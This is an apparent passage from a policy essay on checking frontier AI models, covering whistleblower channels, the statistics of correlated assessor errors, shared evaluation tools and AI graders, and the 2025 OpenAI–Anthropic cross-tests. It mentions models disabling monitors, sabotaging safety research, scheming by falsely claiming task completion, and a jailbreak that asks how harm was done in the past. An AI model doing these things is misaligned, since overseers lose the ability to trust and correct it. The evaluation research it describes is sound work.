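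Under Apollo's arrangement, OpenAI approves some employees for conversations in advance. This may partly protect those employees, who can point to the approval if someone later objects that they talked, but it doesn't protect the rest of the staff. Written rules would help both groups. They could list the subjects an employee may discuss with an evaluator and require OpenAI to give written reasons before punishing anyone over such a discussion. The employee could then appeal to a body outside their management, such as the Safety and Security Committee.

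### Protected channels for dissent

OpenAI already has general protections for employees who raise concerns. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company promises to protect employees from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith, and it expects managers to pass concerns on promptly. The policy also recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general. OpenAI has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. The company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, which may concern the company's conduct.

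AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a frontier developer. AIWI disclosed that it had reviewed OpenAI's earlier policy and discussed it with the company. Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety rules, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. The dismissals show that even a good written policy does little to settle a dispute between employer and employee over whether it applies.

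SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, regardless of company policy. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly.

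If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the law requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof could decide a case in which the two sides give incompatible accounts.

SB 53 protects an employee's report only if it goes to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who told an outside evaluator such as METR about a disabled monitor would not be protected for that conversation, though the same report to the attorney general might qualify. This part of the law does not cover the evaluator's own staff either, because they are not the developer's employees. California could close much of the gap by adding accredited evaluators to the list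 of protected recipients and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential.

Whistleblower laws are designed for danger and wrongdoing. Many disagreements about AI safety are less dramatic, such as a researcher's view that a safety case puts too much weight on one test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for such technical disagreements among its staff. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three reviews it, with one member chosen from names the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides. The employee can appeal to a higher official and can also ask the agency to make the record public.

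Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. Peck argued that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that important equipment could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The agency rejected the argument in 2014 and later turned down an appeal. But it released the documents, so outsiders could read and judge both Peck's reasoning and the agency's reply.

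A developer could adopt this procedure for its safety cases and give its embedded evaluators every dissent on file. Reviews take months at a nuclear regulator and would have to be much faster at a developer, because a model may be out of date within months. Evaluators would at least learn where the company's own experts disagreed, without any employee having to risk an unapproved conversation.

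## How many independent opinions correlated assessors provide

Suppose three evaluators, all free to publish, examine the same model and none reports a serious flaw. Three clean reports are more reassuring than one, but how much more depends on whether the evaluators tend to overlook the same things. Statisticians and software engineers worked out most of the answer in the 1980s, and their results give little hope of making up for weak checks by adding more of them.

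### Averaging estimates that share errors

In the simplest case, *n* assessors all estimate the same number, such as the rate at which a model tampers with its monitoring. They are equally accurate, in that each one's error averages zero and has the same variance, σ². The errors of any two assessors have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

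The variance of the *n* errors added together has two parts. The errors themselves contribute *n*σ², and the correlations between them contribute *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average estimate:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If *m* independent assessors averaged their estimates, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of assessors, the number of fully independent ones who would provide as much information:

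*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Dividing the top and bottom by *n* turns this into 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). When *r* is between 0 and 1, the term (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows but never reaches it, so the effective number stays below 1/*r*. If the assessors are identical (*r* = 1), the effective number is 1.

| Correlation | 2 assessors | 3 assessors | 10 assessors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
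| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The limit exists because averaging shrinks each assessor's separate errors but leaves their shared error unchanged, however many assessors join. For the same reason, Los Alamos and Livermore cannot remove the error they share by comparing predictions.

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They considered a decision-maker who consults several experts and knows how their errors are related. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated how much uncertainty would remain after consulting equally correlated experts, and then how many independent experts would leave the same uncertainty. They focused on jointly normal errors because the mathematics is manageable and the approximation is often reasonable.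 In that case, a plain average of equally good, equally correlated experts uses all the information they have, so no other way of combining their opinions could exceed the limit. The result was unexpected enough that *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) set out to explain it intuitively.

### Flaws that are hard for everyone

Only one evaluator needs to find a flaw, so evaluators don't usually average their results. The important quantity is the chance that they all miss the flaw.

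Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied a similar problem for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each output. This works well if the programs fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee asked what happens if some inputs are harder than others for every team. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write in *Modelling software design diversity* that the same mathematics applies to repeated searches for faults and to the mistakes different people make on one task. It can therefore describe assessors too.

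Let *d* be the difficulty of a flaw, meaning the share of all possible assessors who would miss it. If two assessors work separately, the chance that both miss this particular flaw is *d*². Averaging over all flaws gives

chance that both miss = average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

The first term on the right is the chance for two independent assessors. A variance can't be negative, so the true chance is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every flaw is equally difficult. When the first assessor misses a flaw, the flaw is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to miss it too, even if the assessors don't copy or know each other.

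Suppose each assessor misses 5% of the easier flaws, which make up 80% of the total, and 80% of the hard flaws, which make up the other 20%. Overall, each assessor misses

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 20%.

Two independent assessors who each miss 20% of flaws would both miss 4% of them. These two both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%, and the extra 9 percentage points equal the variance in the miss rate across flaws. Three independent assessors would all miss 0.8%, whereas these three all miss about 10%, nearly all of them hard flaws.

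The correlation between two assessors' misses is the variance of the difficulty divided by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the average miss rate. Here the correlation is 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56. The effective number of three such assessors is therefore about 1.4, and adding more assessors could not raise it above about 1.8.

Correlation between assessors makes additional clean reports weaker evidence of safety. If a model has a 30% chance of having a serious flaw and assessors never raise a false alarm, one clean report lowers that chance to about 8%. Three clean reports from independent assessors would lower it to about 0.3%, but three from these correlated assessors lower it only to about 4%.

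### Flaws that nobody can see

So far, each assessor has had some chance of finding the hard flaws, so enough assessors would eventually find most of them. Now suppose each assessor still misses 5% of the easier flaws but can't find any of the hard ones, perhaps because the evidence is in records that outsiders aren't allowed to open.

| Chance that every assessor misses | 1 assessor | 2 assessors | 3 assessors | 10 assessors |
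|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| Hard flaws missed 80% of the time | 20% | 13% | 10% | 2% |
| Hard flaws always missed | 24% | 20.2% | 20% | 20% |

The last row never falls below 20%. The second assessor catches most of the easier flaws that the first one missed, which leaves almost nothing for later assessors to catch. At that point the money is better spent on giving one assessor a new kind of evidence than on hiring a fourth to look at the old kind.

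These figures also assume that people act on a finding even if only one assessor makes it. If a panel accepts a flaw as real only when most of its members have found it, the panel can reject a real flaw that its best member found. In the original example, with hard flaws missed 80% of the time, a majority of three assessors misses 18.5% of flaws, hardly better than one assessor alone. A majority of nine does worse than a majority of three, missing 19.6%, because five or more of the nine rarely find the same hard flaw. If any single finding counted, the same nine would miss only 2.7%.

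Eckhardt and Lee found that in voting software, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. In one of their hypothetical cases, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added. Safety assessors sometimes raise false alarms, so a panel needs a way to reject bad findings. It should do this by examining the evidence, because a majority vote will tend to reject the findings that were hardest to make.

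### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Eckhardt and Lee had no good data on how much difficulty varies in practice. In 1986, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published the best-known experiment on the question. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

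Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students in senior and graduate computing classes at two universities. It described a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions only by email. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out faults that the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more random cases and checked the results against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that the million cases represented about twenty years of real use.

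The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in about 700 of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126. In two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson reported that they could reject independence with 99% confidence, but the result was 100 standard deviations from what independence would produce, which supports much higher confidence.

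About half of the faults found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, a shortcut that is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

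### The critics and the reply

The result annoyed people who had promoted the technique, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment, in which pairs of programmers wrote flight-control software in six languages, had produced very few identical faults.

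In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles team had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. Even without identical faults, two programs can fail on the same input because of unrelated mistakes in different parts of their code. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the Los Angeles studies that published failure rates. The specification for the flight-control software was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

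The critics had a point about realism, since students wrote all the programs and the longest was only about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this in their original paper, and claimed only that independence failed for the problem they tested. The strongest part of their reply is that a second experiment also found that programs did not fail independently. NASA organised it with four universities and 20 programs, using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and published it as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. David Eckhardt, who led the group, had a theory at stake, but Kelly, one of the critics, was also a member.

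Neither experiment showed that separate versions are useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority of three programs failed in about 40 of a million cases on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, a majority would have failed in about 1. Using three programs was therefore much safer on average than using one, but multiplying failure rates would have greatly understated the risk. Littlewood and colleagues add that some of the three-program combinations were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

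Leveson and Timothy Shimeall later compared ways of removing faults from eight programs, and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who design tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs. If this also holds for AI, an evaluator's tests would be weakest against the flaws that the developer is most likely to have overlooked.

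Experiments that compare many programs written to one specification were rare for decades because they were expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started producing many versions again, now that AI models can write them cheaply.

### Assessors chosen to be different

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same pool, so that an input hard for one team was equally hard for any other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let teams use deliberately different methods. Each flaw now has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the chance that both miss is

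(average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens if the flaws that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than two independent assessors.

In the worked example, suppose the second assessor uses a method suited to the hard flaws. This assessor misses only 5% of hard flaws but 23.75% of the others, so it also misses 20% overall. Both assessors miss the same flaw in 1.75% of cases, compared with 4% for an independent pair and 13% for two assessors who use the first method.

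The second assessor can even be worse than the first. One that misses 10% of the hard flaws and 40% of the others misses 34% overall, so it would not be hired on its individual record. But paired with the original assessor, it leaves only 3.2% of flaws undiscovered. A developer or government that hires the two candidates with the best individual records may well get two assessors that miss the same flaws.

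Littlewood and Miller also proved that, if other things are equal and one success is enough, it is best to spread the available methods as evenly as possible. With five assessors and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They found no comparably simple rule for systems in which two out of three must succeed, and diversity can make such systems worse.

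It is hard to know whether two methods really complement each other. When Littlewood and Miller applied their model to the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the covariance was positive. They found a negative covariance in data from another experiment, which evaluated simple ways of deliberately planting faults in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Even without a negative covariance, if two methods are equally good on average and differ at all in what is hard for them, using one of each should beat using either one twice.

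Keeping teams apart also makes some mistakes harder to prevent. Airbus used separately written software in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Assessors who never talk to each other or to the developer face the same trade-off, because they may stay independent but all misunderstand the system.

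### Finding out the correlation

Using any of these formulas requires knowing *r*, or how the difficulty varies, which is feasible when there are plenty of questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

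Kohli also checked the assumption that all pairs are equally correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a calculation without that assumption gave almost the same effective number. Unequal correlations therefore seem to be a minor problem, at least on that panel.

A bigger problem is that the correlation depends on the questions as well as the judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges, and values between 0.13 and 0.28 for other selections of judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) tested a single pool of 13 judges on three datasets and found a correlation of 0.49 on two and 0.71 on the third. At the higher correlation, any number of such judges would be worth at most about 1.4 independent ones, down from about 2.0. A correlation measured on everyday language tasks is therefore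 a poor guide to how often two evaluators would overlook the same dangerous behaviour.

Evaluators of frontier models have no set of 1,000 known flaws to practise on. Suppose two of them had a joint record of 20 known flaws. The expected number of flaws missed by both would be about one if they were independent, and between two and three if they were like the assessors in the worked example. Chance could easily produce either result in both cases.

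The record would also be biased, because it can include only flaws that somebody eventually found. If the hard flaws in the example never come to light, the record contains only the easier ones, of which each assessor independently misses 5%. Anyone relying on the record would conclude that all three assessors together miss about one flaw in 8,000, when they miss one in five. Researchers can get around this by planting flaws in a model, as UK AISI's researchers did in their game about sandbagging, but they can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

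Agreement between assessors is a poor sign of their reliability because it is very weak evidence about how correlated they are. Suppose two assessors each miss 20% of flaws and never raise a false alarm, and a model has a 30% chance of having a flaw. Both will give it a clean report 71% of the time if they are independent, and 76% of the time if they are perfect duplicates. Because these rates are so close, seeing two clean reports barely helps someone tell which kind of pair wrote them.

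Without data, people have to guess the correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested several ways of asking them to do this. Training and experience with the subject each helped somewhat, and averaging one person's estimates from several methods could also improve the result. It would be sensible for AI evaluators to calculate with both a low guess and a high one, and to distrust any conclusion that holds only for the low one.

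### What a single number leaves out

Even an exact correlation may not show how much adding assessors would help. In the worked example, each assessor misses 5% of the easier flaws and 80% of the hard ones. In a second case, 12.3% of flaws are invisible to everyone and each assessor misses 8.75% of the rest. Both cases have an average miss rate of 20%, a correlation of 0.56, and an effective number of 1.4 for three assessors. Three assessors together miss 10% of flaws in the first case and 12% in the second, but ten would miss only 2% in the first and still miss 12% in the second. Results from pairs of assessors can't distinguish the two cases, however many flaws the pairs examine.

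Eckhardt and Lee anticipated this objection, calling it "questionable" that one correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide. They instead described the whole distribution of difficulty, but admitted that hardly anyone had the data to estimate it.

When failures are rare, the effective number can also make assessors look more independent than they are. The counts that Knight and Leveson published give an average correlation of only about 0.02 between their programs, so the 27 programs have an effective number of about 18. Yet any two programs failed together, on average, about 36 times as often as independent ones would have.

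The two figures are compatible because the chance of a double failure is *a*² + *r* × *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is each program's failure rate and *r* is the correlation between their failures. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases, independence implies one double failure in a million. A correlation of 0.02 raises this to 21 in a million. A small correlation matters more, and is harder to detect, when failures are rarer. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could establish independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it.

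The effective number is therefore most useful as a warning against counting each assessor as an independent opinion. For a safety prediction about a rare and catastrophic failure, it would be better to start by listing the ways the prediction could be false and checking, for each one, whether any assessor has the evidence and the method to notice it. If none does, more assessors of the same kind will not find that flaw.

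## Shared methods, tools and AI graders among evaluators

No one has published a measurement of how often METR, Apollo, UK AISI and CAISI overlook the same flaws. But they share software, tests, ideas and some people, and evaluators increasingly use AI models to read transcripts and grade answers. Researchers have measured how often such models make the same mistakes, so AI grading is the best understood of the possible sources of common error.

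### One toolkit for most evaluators

Inspect, which UK AISI released in May 2024, is free software for testing AI models. It gives a model tasks, scores the results and keeps the transcripts. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* lists Apollo and government bodies besides UK AISI among Inspect's users, and quotes a METR engineer who calls it "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. CAISI (2025) also runs its evaluations in Inspect.

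A companion library, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests. Its maintainers say in *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal on Manifund, that UK AISI, CAISI and METR use it. Some of the tests come with a default AI grader. In the phishing exercise in Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini by default both plays the victim and grades the conversation. Users can pick another model, but evaluators who keep the default will share its mistakes.

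Evaluators who use the same software don't necessarily make the same errors, because they can write their own tests in Inspect. METR had used its own program, Vivaria, since 2023. To measure the effect of switching to Inspect, METR (2026) compared five models on the same tasks in both programs. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. The estimated time horizon of o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. METR suspected that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited these two models slightly better. On a newer set of tasks the gap almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

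The error from the choice of software was therefore small, well within the uncertainty of the estimates. But METR could find this out only because it had a second program, much as the weapons laboratories learn from having separate codes. Apollo Research also gave up its own program. Its *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists drawbacks, including less control over the design and new bugs during the move, but does not mention losing an independent check on Inspect's results.

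Developers also influence how outsiders test. OpenAI advises evaluators on elicitation and asks them to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its coding tool, when they test its models' capabilities. This is a sensible minimum because customers use Codex, but it would be a problem if evaluators relied on that baseline alone. UK AISI went further when it attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, using Codex to build its own attack tool.

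### Shared theories, people and funders

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to act out a scenario with the model under test and another to judge the transcript. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI uses it too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) built on Petri to test whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran all the scenarios and was also one of the models tested.

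The study's account of how sabotage might happen draws on papers from Anthropic, Apollo and Google DeepMind. Joe Benton, the lead author of one of the Anthropic papers, has since moved to METR. If this shared account leaves out a way for models to cause harm, several evaluators may fail to test for it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one route to harm, and they plan to cover others.

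They went beyond repeating Anthropic's test, however, by building a more realistic imitation of Anthropic's coding agent. In 74% of comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from this imitation less test-like than those from standard Petri. They found no sabotage. An AI grader had flagged a few transcripts, but people read some of these and judged every one they read to be a false alarm. Reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal sabotage that the grader missed.

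Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the results as neutral. Anthropic now has less control over the tool, but a fault in its approach would still affect both Anthropic and UK AISI. Meridian's founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect while at UK AISI. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a manual on reading transcripts with AI, lists him under both organisations. Its other authors include staff of CAISI, METR and the research institute RAND. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, has also published a best practice document on evaluation. Shared guidance spreads good habits, such as reading some transcripts by hand before automating the job, but it can also lead evaluators to miss the same problems if the guidance leaves them out.

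There is less evidence about shared funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a philanthropic programme that supported both METR and RAND. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has said that METR accepts donations from individual employees of AI developers, within limits, as Transluce does. Evaluators with the same donors may study the same problems, but none of this proves that a donor has changed a finding. Epoch AI, a research group, lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. If every evaluator published such a list, outsiders could at least see how much their funding overlaps.

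### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company.

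These percentages can't go into the formula for the effective number of assessors, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. Faulty questions may also explain some of the overlap. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and appear to share a mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. A simple score for similarity is

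(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A pair that matched on 91% of questions would score 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, while unrelated models would score about zero. Goel and colleagues refined this score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and including each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

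Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%. Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The researchers caution that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause.

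### Whether the trend has continued

Newer models still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which found a correlation of 0.21 among ten fairly weak judges, also tested some of the strongest models of 2026. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
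| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The full panel of eleven had a much higher effective number of independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three models' majority vote. This can happen when weaker judges outvote better ones, even if the weaker judges add independent information.

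Wrong labels could inflate the highest error correlation. A judge with 92% accuracy makes about 32 errors in 400 pairs, so a dozen wrong labels would account for more than a third of them. But on a separate safety dataset, the same three judges were only 71% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. It would take far more wrong labels to explain that result.

In Kohli's panel, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The models had an effective number of 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human annotators.

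Other studies give mixed evidence on how alike models are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that models had become more distinct since 2024 on many measures of their writing, but more alike on a common measure of overall similarity. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that frontier models from different companies still disagree when they measure the same text, and on one measure their scores correlated at only 0.61. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found about three times as much agreement between two 2026 models as between two 2024 models. But agreement with human readers had grown by a similar factor, so the models may partly be converging on what people think.

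Models can become less similar in style and still miss the same things, so the studies of errors are the most relevant here. They suggest that errors overlap more among the strongest models than among weaker ones. But none of those studies tested whether models overlook the same signs of sabotage.

### A developer's model as judge of its own system

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used Sol to review an attack in which Sol had taken part. A model may judge its own work too leniently even without intending to deceive anyone. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so it seems to come more from a preference for familiar kinds of answers than from recognising a name. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language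 Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges marked answers against specific written criteria.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some of it appears only because judges are unsure about hard questions. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that changing the judge barely changed how models compared, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

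When an AI judge checks for safety flaws, the greater danger is that it has the same flaw. Suppose a faulty reward taught a developer's models that switching off a monitor is an acceptable way to finish a task. Another model with similar training might read a transcript of this behavior and fail to flag it. A judge from a different developer would be less likely to have learned that habit, although it could still share other blind spots.

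Evaluators may not be able to use an outside judge if transcripts can't leave the developer's computers. They could instead run an open-weight model on those computers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were much less accurate. It would therefore be better to use them to pick out extra transcripts for people to read than to give them a vote.

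CAISI has three AI reviewers look for cheating in each transcript, and has reported cases in which their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. Averaging reduces false alarms, but it can discard a case that only one reviewer noticed.

### Sharing data but not analysis

Common methods make it easier to explain a disagreement. If two evaluators use different tasks, software and graders and get different scores, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. METR could trace part of the gap between its results in Vivaria and Inspect because it kept the models and tasks the same. Common methods also let outsiders repeat a test and compare models. Shared software spares evaluators from converting their tests for partners who use other programs, which Apollo had found painful. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that government institutes need results they can compare across developers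 and should build on earlier rounds of testing. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, so ordinary bugs are probably found sooner than in a program that one small team maintains.

OpenAI distinguishes comparing models, which requires a fixed set-up, from finding out the most a model can do, which requires the set-up that suits that model best. Evaluators could run a few common tests for comparison and spend the rest of their time on their own methods.

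Evaluators could also share raw data and analyse it separately, as Los Alamos and Livermore do with old nuclear tests. Transluce will do something like this in its pilot at OpenAI. If a second evaluator received the same transcripts, each could record its findings before seeing the other's. Any disagreement would come from the analysis, since the data would be identical. But neither could find what was missing from the data, such as the agents whose transcripts METR did not receive at first.

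### Planting flaws to measure the overlap

The most direct way to measure how much evaluators' errors overlap would be to give them models with known flaws. An organisation with no stake in the outcome could plant 100 different flaws in copies of an open-weight model, mix in some sound copies, and send them all to several evaluators. Each evaluator would try to name the flaws using its normal methods. Naming them matters because two evaluators may reject the same model for different reasons.

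Researchers have tried a similar design with people. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 auditors received randomly assigned records of research, judged whether someone had sabotaged the work, and had five guesses at how. To measure how much evaluators overlap in the flaws they miss, the organiser would need to have every evaluator examine every flaw and record which ones each missed.

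Suppose two evaluators look for the same 100 flaws, and each has a 20% chance of missing any given flaw. They would both miss about 4 of the flaws if their errors were independent, and about 13 if their errors were as correlated as those of the assessors in the earlier worked example. Two independent evaluators would both miss nine or more only about 2% of the time, so 100 flaws should usually be enough to tell these cases apart.

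The organiser could then change one thing and repeat the exercise with new flaws. If two evaluators missed far fewer of the same flaws after switching to different AI graders, the shared grader was probably responsible for the earlier overlap. If they still missed the same kinds of flaw, the cause might be a shared theory, or those flaws might be hard for anyone to find.

Developers could also test evaluators on flaws that nobody planted. When a developer discovers misbehaviour itself, it could give several evaluators the affected checkpoint and records before telling them what it found. This would test them only on failures that the developer had caught.

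## Rival developers as checkers of each other

Only a developer's competitors train models comparable to its own, so they meet even the weapons laboratories' stricter definition of a peer. But unlike Los Alamos and Livermore, which share an owner and sell nothing, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. The two companies tried checking each other's models in the summer of 2025.

### What each company tested

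OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's models in June and July 2025 and published the results simultaneously on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public, and OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public interface. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

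OpenAI concentrated on four areas:

- Instruction hierarchy is the order of priority among a model's instructions, with the developer's rules above the user's requests. OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when a user pressed them over several messages to break their rules.
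- Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini resisted most of these attempts, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. The disguise that worked best on the Claude models was to ask how people had done the harmful thing in the past.
- Hallucination means stating something false as fact. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements. On questions about real people, o3 refused almost ten times less often. It gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones.
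- For scheming, OpenAI used 13 artificial scenarios that it had designed with Apollo, and ran each 100 times. In one, the model could claim to have finished an impossible coding task. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

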